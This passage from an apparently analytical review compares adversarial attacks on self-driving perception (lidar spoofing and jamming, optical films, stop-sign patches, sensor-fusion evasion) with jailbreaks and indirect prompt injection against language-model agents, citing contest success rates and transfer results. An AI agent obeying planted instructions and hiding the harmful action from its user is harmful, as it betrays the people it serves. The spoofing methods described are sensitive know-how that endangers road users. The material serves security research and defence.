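Later success rates for token search vary too much for a single figure to be useful. In *AnchorRep* (2026), the method succeeded on 77% of requests to Mistral and 5% of requests to Llama-3-8B, both open models. But a low rate may partly reflect a weak search. *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (2026) describes a newer search that reached 90.2% on Llama 2, compared with 43.9% for Zou's method.

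Adversarial strings built on one model have become harder to transfer to others. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) tested strings built on a small Qwen model against other models acting as agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks. The strings succeeded 25–36% of the time on other Qwen models, at most 7.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and less than 2% on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

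Against language models, attacks written in ordinary language often work better than text produced by gradient methods. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Attacker Moves Second* that simple algorithms break defences for image models far more effectively than people can, while human experts routinely outperform automated attacks on language models. They call gradient methods for text "still unreliable". In their own tests, they combined several methods, including programs that use a language model to repeatedly rewrite an attack based on the results, and broke 12 published defences, most of them more than 90% of the time. Two defences against prompt injection that had let through as little as 1% of a fixed set of attacks let through more than 95% when attackers could adapt.

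*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to plant instructions in emails, web pages and code that an agent would read. In 32 of the 41 scenarios, an attempt counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and gave the user no sign of it. Most of the others required only the action. Success rates varied by model, from 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

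All 13 models in the contest date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. When the organisers replayed a set of successful attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. They have repeated the contest several times, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the AI developer Reflection.

### What each attacker has to work with

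A poster deceived a detector in 83% of frames, and prompt injections in a contest succeeded in 0.5% of attempts, but these percentages measure different things and don't show that the poster was far more effective. The poster's makers filmed it only after a long optimization, so the 83% describes a finished product. The 0.5% covers every idea that hundreds of contestants tried, including the bad ones. The attackers' working conditions are easier to compare.

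| Condition | Object aimed at a robotaxi | Text aimed at a chatbot or agent |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Continuous colour and brightness, distorted by printing and viewing | Discrete tokens, which arrive exactly as written |
| Another try | A new print, and another car passing | A new message, within seconds |
| Feedback | Usually only how the car moves | The model's reply, at least in rehearsal |
| Presence | Somebody has to place the object | None |
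| Transfer to unknown models | Good for recent patterns, on research detectors | Poor for token strings, often good for plain language |
| Human notice | Passers-by can see it but may not recognize it | Often nobody reads the text |

Attacks on image models are easier to compute because the inputs are continuous. Goodfellow's method needs one gradient calculation, whereas the standard token search, according to Nasr's group, takes 500 steps of 512 trial runs each, or 256,000 runs for a string of 20 tokens. An attack that has to work in physical conditions loses much of that advantage. Lyu's camouflage took about 20 hours to compute on one graphics processor, and it then had to be printed and used to cover a car.

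Being able to retry helps someone attacking a language model. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^n$. At a success rate of 8.5% per attempt, an attacker needs 8 attempts for an even chance of success. At 0.5%, they need about 139, which would take an afternoon by hand and much less time with a program. Real attempts are not independent. Nobody got past Claude Opus 4.5 in 24 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, so for some goals persistence alone was not enough. Across the whole contest, however, successes rose roughly in line with attempts. Someone who puts up a poster at a busy junction also gets many tries, one for every robotaxi that passes, but every try uses the same pattern until they go back and replace the poster.

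The difference in feedback is large for jailbreaks and smaller for prompt injection. Contestants saw the earlier conversation, knew which action they had to cause, and could read the agent's response. Dziemian's group therefore treats its success rates as an upper bound for attacks that get a single turn. Someone who hides an instruction on a web page may never learn what a stranger's agent did with it, but can usually test it first on the same commercial model with an ordinary account.

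Robotaxi attackers mostly can't query the system they are targeting. Sato's group assumed that the attacker would buy or rent the same model of car and study its software, which is realistic for driver assistance but not for Waymo, which doesn't sell its cars. Attacks on face recognition are also physical, but many of the target systems accept queries over the internet. According to Wei and colleagues, one method cut the number of queries needed to design a face sticker from thousands to dozens. An open interface to the model seems to matter more than whether the attack is physical.

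Having to be physically present limits how many targets an attacker can reach and exposes them to witnesses and cameras. This requirement protects a warehouse more than a street, because outsiders can't normally walk in. But warehouses accept goods from outsiders, and a parcel could carry a printed pattern or a written instruction inside.

The evidence suggests that physical attacks are no harder to transfer from one model to another than text attacks. Keeping a model secret protects GPT-5 fairly well against token strings made for other models, but it would not have protected most of the detectors that DiffSign and Lyu's camouflage deceived. DiffSign also registered as a real sign on two commercial cars in 97% of runs. Plain-language attacks vary more in how well they transfer. Those that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked on other models 44–81% of the time, while none of those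 that had succeeded against a Qwen model worked on Opus.

Attacks would probably transfer less well to robotaxis, because the unfamiliar detectors in Lyu's tests all built the same kind of bird's-eye grid as the one the group attacked. A research detector is also a much simpler target than a system that adds lidar and radar. Even so, the transfer results weaken the argument that black-box models make driving systems hard to attack.

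Many people would find a DiffSign poster odd without knowing that it was dangerous. When Ma, Wang and colleagues surveyed 121 people, only 21% thought a DiffSign image contained a real sign, but only 41% thought it was something they might see in daily life. Strings from a token search usually look like gibberish, so a person or a simple filter could spot them. A planted instruction in plain language is harder to notice because it can pass for part of an email, and the user often sees only the agent's final answer. Still, it is difficult to keep signs of the attack out of that answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but in roughly half of those its answer gave the attack away or failed another of the contest's tests. The published success rates leave out such cases, so they understate how often the models did what the attacker wanted.

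Overall, the comparison suggests that physical attacks are harder, but changing viewpoints, the reason Lu's group gave in 2017, are not the main reason. Attackers can now largely prepare for them by optimizing over many views. They still can seldom rehearse on the real system, learn little from a failure, and have to go to the site for every change. These obstacles would stop a casual attacker more reliably than a well-funded one with a test track and a similar vehicle. They are also smaller if a robot uses a language model that anyone can query, because the attacker can then rehearse at home and needs to visit the site only once.

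## Deceiving the sensors, and whether a second sensor catches it

Sensor spoofing makes the recording itself wrong, whereas a camera records a deceptive poster accurately and the model then misinterprets it. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) attributes spoofing to the attacker's signal reaching the sensor through the same physical channel as a genuine one, so the sensor registers it as genuine. Spoofing has no close counterpart in attacks on chatbots, because text reaches them intact and software can attach a cryptographic signature that reveals any change on the way, but reflected light normally carries no such signature.

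### False and missing lidar points

A lidar converts the delay $t$ of an echo into a distance, $d = ct/2$, where $c$ is the speed of light. If a false pulse reaches the receiver 100 nanoseconds after the lidar fires, ahead of the echo from a pedestrian 25 metres away, the lidar may record a point at 15 metres instead. Each nanosecond of error moves the point by 15 centimetres.

To make a false car appear, an attacker has to place many points precisely, which requires knowing when the lidar will fire. *Remote Attacks on Automated Vehicles Sensors* (2015) included a relay attack, which sends the lidar's own pulses back to it late. A relay can't make an object appear closer than the attacker's device, so later groups predicted the firing schedule. In *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (2023), Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues injected more than 6,000 points across more than 80 degrees of a lidar's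 view. Earlier attacks that made objects appear had used about 200 points, far fewer than the 2,000 or so that a nearby car produces, so they had needed a pattern that exploited a weakness in the detection model. Sato's group had enough points to copy the shape of a car, which even a perfect model would report as a car.

The group studied nine lidars and found that only one, a Velodyne model from 2016, let an attacker choose the shape that the false points formed. Another early Velodyne fires two lasers at once, so false points appeared in pairs at the same distance. Newer lidars vary the timing of each pulse at random or give their pulses a recognizable pattern, called a fingerprint. Manufacturers introduced these features mainly to stop nearby lidars from interfering with each other. A random shift of 100 nanoseconds moves a false point by 15 metres, enough to break up the outline of a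 car. The group still injected stray points into all five newer lidars in this test, from 28 points on one model to more than 19,000 on another.

Hiding an object takes less control. *A Survey on Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-based Machine Learning Perception* (Kim and Kaur, 2024) explains that a lidar treats a missing echo as the absence of an object. One earlier attack made a pedestrian's points appear so close to the sensor that the lidar discarded them as unreliable, but the attacker again had to know the firing schedule. Sato's group instead flooded the receiver with rapid pulses. Whenever the lidar fired, a false pulse masked the real echo, and the object's points scattered to random distances. This removed more than 5,000 points from a 10-by-10-metre area, enough to hide five cars.

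Random timing therefore blocked the attack that makes a robotaxi brake for nothing, but not the one that could make it hit somebody. Fingerprints did not stop attacks for long either. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) adapted the flooding attack to lidars with fingerprints and built a system that follows a moving car and keeps the laser aimed at its sensor. Their removal test is weaker evidence about robotaxis because the research vehicle, which ran the open-source driving system Autoware, had an early Velodyne lidar and travelled at 5 km/h on a closed road at night.

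Jin, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *PhantomLiDAR*, manipulated a lidar's output with electromagnetic interference, so an attacker may not need a laser. Randomly timed light pulses may offer less protection against an attack on the electronics than against a laser attack.

Lidar spoofing is also a threat to warehouse robots that find their position by matching laser readings to a map. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) reports the first real-world attack of this kind on a lidar-equipped robot travelling a long distance. *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026) extended the attack to work regardless of the shape of the surroundings, but the attacker has to know the lidar's scan pattern, and random pulse timing can prevent the attack. The paper also proposes a defence that compares the lidar's position estimate with readings from the robot's inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation. If the estimated position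 jumps but the inertial sensors record no movement, the lidar is probably wrong. The defence suppressed abrupt errors, although its settings are hard to choose for an unfamiliar route. Safety-rated scanners also rely on reflected laser light, so their makers have to consider false light as well.

### Cameras, radar and satellite positioning

Strong light can blind a camera by saturating its pixels. A more selective attack uses the lens and the automatic exposure. Bright light reflecting between the lens elements creates ghost images, and the exposure control darkens the rest of the picture to compensate. *Remote Perception Attacks against Camera-based Object Recognition Systems and Countermeasures* (2023) used both effects to create false objects and change how real ones appear, all from a distance. Projecting a pattern into the camera leaves nothing on the street for an inspector to find.

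Car radar commonly sends a radio wave whose frequency rises steadily. By the time an echo returns, the outgoing frequency has risen further, and the radar calculates the distance from the difference between the two frequencies. An attacker can imitate an obstacle by sending a signal with a suitable frequency difference, or hide a real obstacle by drowning out its echo with interference. *SoK: The Next Frontier in AV Security* (2026), a review of attacks on driverless-car perception, lists both.

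A satellite receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of signals from several satellites. These signals are very weak at ground level, so a nearby transmitter can drown them out with imitations. A timing error of one microsecond corresponds to 300 metres of distance. *SoK: Rethinking Sensor Spoofing Attacks against Robotic Vehicles* (2022) describes this kind of spoofing as more mature than other kinds. Satellite spoofing is a greater threat to a drone over open ground than to a robotaxi that also compares lidar readings with a detailed map. Warehouse robots seldom use satellite positioning indoors.

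### Altering the optics

In August 2026, Marco Calipari and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich won the best paper award at VehicleSec, a vehicle-security conference, for what they call a perspective-shift attack, which needs no false signal. According to USENIX's *VehicleSec '26 Technical Sessions* (2026), they used a film that bends light by a fixed angle. When the film covers a lidar or camera, its view is shifted away from the direction the software assumes.

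They tested it in simulation, in the laboratory and on a real autonomous research vehicle. A shift of 20° significantly disrupted lane detection from camera images and odometry, the estimate of the vehicle's own motion, from lidar scans. Such errors could send a vehicle into the opposite lane. Object detectors also put objects in the wrong places. By simple geometry, a 20° shift would make a car 20 metres straight ahead appear about 7 metres to one side, roughly two lanes away. The detectors remained almost as confident as before, so a system that watches for falling confidence scores would miss the attack. They propose looking for optical traces of the film and checking whether the scene makes sense.

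Laskov (2026), in *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches*, notes that the attacker has to touch the sensor, but that the sensors can be reached from outside the car. A robotaxi often waits at the kerb with nobody inside to see the attacker, although its other cameras would probably record them.

*Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) describes a similar attack that uses a small scratch on the front of a camera. When a suitable bright light is in view, the scratch produces a streak that biases the software's distance estimates. Unlike a sticker on a sign, which affects every car that passes it, the scratch affects a single car wherever it goes, even long after the attacker has left. Operators can respond by inspecting lenses, but that doesn't help against stickers.

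### Checking the signal

Jamming a lidar leaves obvious traces. Yoshida, Sato and colleagues (2026) found in *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* that hardly any point in a jammed area had a neighbour within 5 centimetres, whereas real surfaces produce dense clusters. A car that detects jamming can stop safely, but it still can't locate a pedestrian hidden by the attack, because the finished scan no longer contains that information.

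Yoshida's group therefore worked with the full waveform, the record of all the light a receiver registers after each pulse. A lidar normally discards this record after picking out the strongest peak. Many newer lidars also have several receivers. The attacker's beam is wider than the lidar and produces the same pattern in all of them, while genuine echoes differ because each receiver points at a different spot. The group trained a neural network to find and remove the attacker's pulses. In simulated attacks, the network recovered more than 80% of the points, while subtracting the average pattern recovered less than half.

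The researchers then jammed a lidar they had developed with a major supplier. Without the defence, detectors found almost no vehicles. With it, the best detector found 92% of the hidden vehicles when the lidar was stationary and 73% in driving tests at up to 30.5 km/h. These results are more impressive because the network was trained only on simulated data. But the detector still missed about a quarter of the hidden vehicles in the driving tests, so the defence is better suited to helping a car stop safely than to letting it keep driving.

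Nonaka, Matsuno and colleagues (2026), in *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit*, try to reject false pulses before the lidar calculates a distance. Existing fingerprints use pairs of pulses with a random gap between them. In a flood of false pulses, some pair will have roughly the right gap by chance. Nonaka's group also varies the relative strength of the two pulses. For shot $k$, with gap $\Delta t_k$ and strength ratio $r_k$, the lidar accepts a measured pair only if

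$$|\Delta\hat t-\Delta t_k|\le\tau \quad\text{and}\quad |\hat r-r_k|\le\epsilon,$$

where $\tau$ and $\epsilon$ are small tolerances. The ratio survives the journey because both pulses follow the same path and weaken by the same factor. Under attack, an ordinary lidar recorded none of the points on a pedestrian 40 metres away correctly. With the double fingerprint, it recorded 73% correctly, and the pedestrian was visible again in the scan.

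In this indoor proof of concept, the group scanned the scene twice at different laser strengths and applied the check to the recordings afterwards, so the chip has not yet run the check in real time. Both groups tested their defences against a known jamming attack, not one redesigned to defeat them. Fingerprints based on timing alone failed once researchers adapted the attack, and adaptive attackers broke most of the language-model defences that Nasr's group tested.

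Vanderbilt University's *Blinded by the Beam* (2026) describes a detector for laser patterns in camera images. Simple filters and colour analysis find the obvious streaks, and a check on the image's geometry finds subtler patterns. The detector was over 90% accurate in real time on a compact computer, but that may not be enough by itself. If it wrongly flagged even 5% of clean frames, a camera taking ten frames a second would raise a false alarm every two seconds on average, so a car would have to wait for several alarms in a row before reacting.

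Signal checks still seem necessary even with better detection models. Chandorkar, Krink and colleagues tested four lidar detectors against five kinds of attack on two public driving datasets. Their results, summarized in Bergische Universität Wuppertal's *ECCV 2026 Paper Acceptance* (2026), show that recent designs score higher on clean data but are about as vulnerable as designs from years ago. Some larger models were more sensitive than simpler ones to structured shifts in the points. Under attack, the detectors missed pedestrians and cyclists first. Some kept a good overall score while getting a vehicle's heading badly wrong, which matters because the planner uses the heading to predict where the vehicle will go. The group excluded objects that the detectors had already missed without an attack, which many earlier studies had counted as successful attacks.

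### When sensors disagree

A second sensor provides a check that doesn't depend on recognizing the attack. If a laser erases a pedestrian from the lidar scan, the camera still shows the pedestrian. If a film turns the lidar's view by 20°, the cars it detects no longer line up with those in the camera image. *Navigating Threats* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2024) states that sensor fusion is based on the assumption that at least one sensor will provide reliable information under most conditions. That assumption holds in many of the attacks described so far, but the system also has to work out which sensor is reliable.

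When two sensors disagree, the car may be able to tell that one is wrong but not which one. If the car accepts an object when either sensor reports it, an attacker has to deceive both to hide a pedestrian, but only one to make a false obstacle appear. If the car requires both sensors to agree, jamming the lidar is enough to hide a pedestrian, while creating a false obstacle requires deceiving both. The first rule is safer for pedestrians but causes more needless stops. A third sensor, such as radar, can settle the disagreement by majority vote if the attacker has deceived only one sensor and the radar can detect the object.

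Many systems take a weighted average of measurements instead of voting, with more weight on the more precise sensor. A standard method weights each measurement by $1/\sigma^2$, where $\sigma$ is its typical error. Suppose a camera estimates distance to within 2 metres and a lidar to within 0.1 metres. The weights are 0.25 and 100, so the lidar accounts for 99.75% of the result. If the camera correctly reports a car 20 metres away and a spoofed lidar reports 30 metres, the combined estimate is 29.98 metres. A separate consistency check could easily detect this disagreement, which is five times the camera's typical error, but the combined estimate doesn't show it.

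Learned fusion models may behave similarly, because lidar is nearly always right about distance in ordinary training data. *What Would Trojans Do?* (2023) found that attacks on the camera alone had little effect on safety in simulated driving because the fusion system relied heavily on lidar, while attacks on the lidar were especially harmful. The attackers in that study altered sensor data through malicious software, so the results don't show how easily a laser could produce the same data.

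A consistency check between camera and lidar can still miss false lidar points, because a camera measures direction well but distance badly. Points placed directly behind or in front of a real car can match the camera's picture of it. Researchers at Duke University and elsewhere named this the frustum attack, after the pyramid-shaped region of space that a box in a camera image could represent. All eight perception algorithms they tested were vulnerable to it, including those that combined camera and lidar, which had resisted cruder lidar spoofing. The attacker must still place points precisely, which newer lidars make much harder. Duke University's *WARNING* gives a plain-language account of the attack.

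A slow sensor can also be too late to correct a fast one. Common autopilots react to a drone's gyroscope immediately but compare it with satellite positions only at longer intervals. In a study presented at VehicleSec, Han and Kim exploited this delay with a false gyroscope signal that changed the drone's flight before the comparison revealed it. More than 85% of attempts steered the drone to within 10 metres of a chosen line. A robotaxi's sensors update at more similar rates, but it too has only about a second to resolve a disagreement between them about a pedestrian.

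### One object, two deceived sensors

Chi and colleagues argued that an example built against one sensor's model will not mislead another's. This is true of ink on paper, which barely changes a lidar scan, but not of a solid object, whose surface affects both the camera image and the scan. An attacker can search for a shape that raises the error of both the camera and lidar models. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* lists 3D-printed objects made to defeat camera-lidar fusion among the known attacks. In that case the sensors agree, so comparing them doesn't reveal the attack.

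In a simpler attack, also presented at VehicleSec, Yahia, Alla and colleagues placed flat mirrors near a vehicle running Autoware. According to USENIX's summary, the mirrors hid real obstacles and created false ones, and the software classified one kind of false reading as a vehicle with 74% confidence. The errors led to emergency braking. Random timing and fingerprints can't prevent this attack, because the reflected light comes from the lidar itself and carries the correct fingerprint. A camera facing the mirror also records the reflected scene, so its images may match the lidar's false reading, although radar or a detailed map might still reveal the error.

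An attacker can also give each sensor its own false signal and make the signals match. Khan and Hasan (2026), in *Cross-Modal Phantom*, added a false object to the camera image and a matching cluster of lidar points in 400 recorded scenes. The perception model accepted the object in 85.5% of attempts, which shows that a second sensor often fails to expose a false object when both signals agree. However, they edited the data directly instead of building the equipment, so the result doesn't show that an attacker could align both signals on a moving car. Randomly timed lidar pulses would make the lidar half of the attack particularly difficult.

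This evidence most strongly supports the view that physical attacks are harder. The precise false objects in early lidar research depended on predictable sensors, and fusion forces an attacker to deceive several sensors in the same place at the same time. The main exceptions are jamming, which is hard to conceal, and specially shaped objects, which have to work against models the attacker usually can't inspect. The evidence also gives some support to the view that physical attacks do greater harm, because a chatbot company can change its model within days, whereas giving lidar a better fingerprint requires new hardware in every car. The convergence between robots and chatbots makes little difference here, since a safer language model cannot restore an echo that the lidar never recorded. Tesla's camera-only cars avoid lidar spoofing, but if their cameras are deceived, they have no second kind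 of ranging sensor to check the cameras against.

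## Whether a detection error becomes a crash

A detector that misses a stop sign in one camera frame processes another frame about a twentieth of a second later, from slightly closer. The error affects how the car moves only if it outlasts both the tracker, which fills short gaps in detection, and any longer-term memory of the sign. The car then runs the sign only if the error lasts until the car is too close to stop, and it crashes only if something is crossing its path.

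Few researchers study whether an attack on a learned model makes the whole vehicle fail. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reviews attacks that did. Of the 9,748 papers the search returned, 21 qualified. Most of the 21 used simulators and assumed that the attacker had access to the model's internals, and only one reported collisions with pedestrians. Because the review includes only attacks that caused failures, it can't show how often attacks don't cause them.

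### Forty-five frames

A car approaching a stop sign at 30 mph, or 13.4 metres per second, and braking at 6 metres per second squared needs $v^2/2a = 13.4^2/12 \approx 15$ metres to stop, ignoring any delay before the brakes engage. If the detector can first find the sign at 45 metres, the car covers the 30 metres in between in 2.2 seconds, during which a camera taking 20 frames a second records about 45 frames. An attacker who wants the car to run the sign has to defeat the system for that whole stretch, after which the car can no longer stop in time.

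Suppose a single detection of a sign in any of 45 frames is enough to make the car stop, and that each frame is independent of the others. An altered sign that the detector misses in 90% of frames stays hidden in all 45 with probability $0.9^{45}$, which is under 1%. A false sign that the detector reports in only 10% of frames appears at least once with probability $1-0.9^{45}$, which is more than 99%. The hiding attack therefore almost always fails and the appearing attack almost always works, even though the hiding attack's success rate per frame is nine times as high.

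A tracker can reverse this. With the settings that Wang and colleagues took from Apollo, Baidu's driving software, a tracker confirms an object after four detections in a row and drops it after six misses in a row. If frames are independent and the detector finds the sign in 10% of them, the chance of four detections in a row somewhere in the 45 frames is only about 0.4%. The hiding attack would then nearly always succeed, and the false sign would nearly always fail. Predicting what a car will do therefore requires knowing how its software combines frames, as well as the per-frame rate.

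Errors in real frames are correlated. The car moves only 67 centimetres from one frame to the next, so the sign's size, angle and lighting hardly change, and a detector that has just missed the sign will probably miss it again. Errors therefore come in runs, and where the runs fall depends on distance. A hiding rate of about 90% could mean the detector misses the sign in the first 40 frames and finds it in the last five, between 18 and 15 metres away. Those five detections would be enough for the tracker to confirm the sign, and the car would just manage to stop. Runs can also help the attacker. If the 45 frames behave like five independent blocks, and one detection is enough to stop the car, the chance of hiding the sign throughout rises from under 1% to $0.9^5$, or 59%.

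The attacker's task also depends on how hard the car brakes. A car that brakes at a gentler 3.4 metres per second squared needs 26 metres to stop from 30 mph, so the attacker has to hide the sign for only 1.4 seconds.

### Stop signs in a full driving system

In 2023, Wang and colleagues tested published attacks on such a chain. They printed full-size stop signs with patterns from three attack methods, including the stickers of Eykholt's group, and filmed them from 45 metres down to 4 metres. They kept the sign at the roadside, where a driver would pass it, whereas earlier researchers had moved the camera straight towards it. They ran four detectors on the film and measured how often each found the sign in each of nine distance bands. They fed those rates into a simulator, where a tracker, Apollo's planner and a speed controller from OpenPilot drove a car at 25, 30 and 35 mph (40 to 56 km/h),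 ten times at each speed.

Averaged over the distance bands, the attacks hid the sign in 5% to 71% of frames, depending on the method and the detector, but the simulated car never crossed the stop line. The patterns worked at long range but mostly failed at the distances where the car needed to detect the sign. One pattern cut a detector's success rate to 38% at 20 to 25 metres, but at 15 to 20 metres, just before the braking point for 30 mph, the detector still found the sign in 90% of frames, so the tracker registered it in time for the car to stop.

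The 71% figure also overstates what the attack achieved. That detector, an early version of YOLO, could not find even the unaltered stop sign in the five farthest of the nine bands. By the same count, it missed the unaltered sign 66% of the time, so the stickers added about five percentage points.

The group then redesigned the attacks to account for the car's movement. A sign's size in the image, $s$, is inversely proportional to its distance, so for a car moving at constant speed, the number of frames in which the sign has a given size is proportional to $1/s^2$. The sign is therefore small in most frames. The group weighted sizes by how often they occur, whereas earlier attackers had weighted them equally. The group also ignored distances at which the car could no longer stop. On average, the car ran the sign in 20% of runs with the first change alone, 28% with the second alone, and about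 70% with both.

They repeated the exercise with another group's published T-shirt pattern, which hides the wearer from a detector. The table gives the results for YOLOv5, the newest detector in the study.

| Speed | Ran stop sign, published attack | Ran stop sign, redesigned attack | Hit pedestrian, published attack | Hit pedestrian, redesigned attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 0% | 10% | 0% | 70% |
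| 30 mph | 0% | 80% | 10% | 80% |
| 35 mph | 0% | 100% | 60% | 90% |

The attacks worked better on faster cars. A faster car needs more distance to stop, so it has to detect the sign from further away, where the sign looks small and the patterns work best. At 25 mph, even the redesigned stop-sign attack failed until the group adjusted it again, and then it worked in one run out of ten.

According to the paper's abstract, none of the earlier attacks achieved any system-level effect. That is true of the stop-sign attacks in the main test, but not of the T-shirt attack on pedestrian detection. In the group's own tests across three detectors, the published T-shirt led to a collision in 47% of runs, and the redesigned one in 82%.

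Even for stop signs, the zero result depends on the settings. When the group limited the car to gentler braking at 35 mph, one of the published attacks made it run the sign in 20% of trials with Apollo's tracker settings and in 50% with Autoware's. The simulator also dropped detections at random within each distance band, whereas misses on a road would cluster. Clustered misses leave longer gaps, which make a tracker drop an object, so the random misses probably favoured the car. Other conditions favoured the attacker, who knew the detector's internals and faced a car with no lidar to check the camera against. Wang's group did not test a real vehicle in that study.

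### Cars that remember signs

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested similar patterns on four cars sold in the United States, from the 2023 and 2024 model years. To protect the manufacturers, they named five candidates, including the Tesla Model 3 and the Toyota Camry, and did not reveal which one they hadn't tested. They developed the patterns using two public detectors and hoped the patterns would also work on the cars.

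The researchers tested 30 combinations of three attack methods, two source detectors and five pairings of car and sign, driving each one three times. In 28 combinations, the pattern had no effect. In the other two, which involved the same car, it hid a stop sign every time. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers' tests of transfer to unfamiliar models. The published rates also didn't indicate which attack would work. The method with the highest reported rate, 89.8%, failed on every car, while one with a reported rate of 18.9% produced one of the two successes.

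The group then tested how long the cars kept a sign in memory. They parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, hid the sign for up to a minute, and drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still treated the sign as present after a minute, whereas an ordinary tracker drops a hidden object within about three seconds. These cars evidently store a sign's type and position until they have driven past it, a design the group calls spatial memorization.

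This kind of memory brings back the rule that one detection is enough. Divide the approach into $m$ stretches, each just long enough for the car to store a sign it detects. Let $h_j$ be the chance that a hiding attack works in stretch $j$, and $a_j$ the chance that an appearing attack does. Then

$$P_{\text{hide}} = \prod_{j=1}^{m} h_j, \qquad P_{\text{appear}} = 1-\prod_{j=1}^{m}(1-a_j).$$

With five stretches and a 50% chance of fooling the detector in each, the hiding attack succeeds 3% of the time and the appearing attack 97%. The group rescored earlier attacks this way, assuming that the attacker knew the detector's internals. The success rate of the best hiding attack fell from 87% of frames to 45% of approaches, and the rates of two others fell from around 50% to between 5% and 7%. The same paper that described the best hiding attack also described an appearing attack, which had fooled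 the detector in only about a third as many frames but succeeded in 88% of approaches. The formula probably exaggerates the gap because it treats the stretches as independent.

Memory explains only part of the low success rate. The one car without memory resisted all six attacks the group tried on it, and the car that the patterns deceived had memory. Some patterns may not have transferred to the commercial detectors, and the group calls memory only a potential major factor.

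The test conditions also favoured the cars. The group drove on the roof of a car park at 5 mph, a speed at which a car takes 20 seconds to cover 45 metres. At 30 mph on a road, it would take 3.4 seconds, leaving about a sixth of the time to detect and store each sign. The group judged success by the sign displayed on the dashboard, which doesn't show whether a car would have braked.

The same memory makes a false sign more effective, because the car retains even a brief detection until it has passed the spot. This may be one reason two commercial cars registered the DiffSign posters so reliably. A false stop sign usually causes a needless stop, which is less dangerous than missing a real sign, although a driver close behind may not react in time. Memory is also much less useful for pedestrians than for signs, because a person the car detected ten seconds ago has moved, so the software has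 to rely on recent frames.

### When one network does the driving

A pure end-to-end model may have no tracker, so one bad frame can change the planned path immediately. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues call end-to-end models highly vulnerable because they act directly on raw sensor data, and found they were the second most common target, after perception modules. But the next frame produces a new plan, so the attacker still has to sustain the error across frames, as with the dirty road patch.

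Many tests of these models can't show whether that happens, because they run in open loop. The researcher feeds the model recorded or live data and compares its planned path with the path a good driver took, but the car doesn't follow the plan. *AD$^2$* (2026) calls such tests insufficient. In *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks* (Mohan, Xie and colleagues, 2026), path-predicting models ran live in an Audi Q8 while the researchers altered the models' input, a list of numbers describing the car, the lane and nearby traffic. Some predicted paths ended about 8 metres from the right place. The Audi wasn't following them, so the test couldn't show whether it would have hit anything or recovered.

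*Off the Rails* (2026) shows how much an open-loop result can depend on the recording. On one recorded drive, a patch designed to cause collisions succeeded against all four end-to-end planners tested, but over many drives it lowered one planner's average score by at most 3.3%. On the single drive, a patch of random texture also scored 100% for success against one planner without changing its collision rate, so the success measure was unreliable.

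In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) attacked three complete driving programs while each was controlling a simulated car, so errors could affect how the car drove. The programs came unmodified from the CARLA Leaderboard, a public competition held in the CARLA driving simulator, and used cameras without lidar. The attacker knew the internals of each program's neural network but nothing about the code around it, and could place one fixed patch in the scene.

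Patches designed to stop the car worked on all three programs. Patches designed to steer it out of its lane or past a turn at first failed completely, even though they deceived the network. In TCP, for example, the network's planned path bent to the left, but the steering command did not follow. TCP and another program, NEAT, compare the planned direction with the direction to the next route point, based on satellite positioning. If the two differ too much, the program steers towards the route point instead. When Wong's group switched off this rule in TCP, the car left its lane. The patches still failed on NEAT without the rule, probably because of the controller that turns its path into steering commands.

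The group calculated that the rule alone makes steering attacks on TCP impossible in at least 30% of locations in the simulated town. The rule checks only direction, which is probably why it did nothing against the stopping patches. An attacker who knew about the rule could also look for places where a dangerous path stays within the rule's limits.

Simulators leave out some of the delays and noise of real hardware. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (Nguyen, Lee and Husain, 2026) tested attacks on small robot cars that followed a track at 1 to 2 metres per second, using one camera and a network that predicted where to steer. Each run had five seconds of normal driving and eight seconds of attack. Most of the attacks assumed that the attacker had already broken into the car's software. The exception used a projector outside the car to cast false lane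 lines onto the track. It shifted the steering by 0.27 on the car's own scale, more than a third of the 0.72 shift produced by replacing the steering target in software.

Cutting the frame rate by about 75% hardly affected the steering, but that result depends on the cars' low speed. A car at 30 mph would travel about 1.8 metres between frames if its camera slowed from 30 to 7.5 frames a second. The group measured steering, not crashes, and its cars had no second sensor and no defences.

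### Steering another car off its route

A patch fixed to the street affects a car for a few seconds. *Beyond Crash* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies an attack that continues as the car drives. In the paper's system, JackZebra, the attacker drives ahead of a self-driving car with a screen on the back of the attacking vehicle, watches how the car behind responds, and changes the picture accordingly. The aim is to lead the car to a place the attacker has chosen, without a crash or anything that would alarm a passenger who doesn't know the city.

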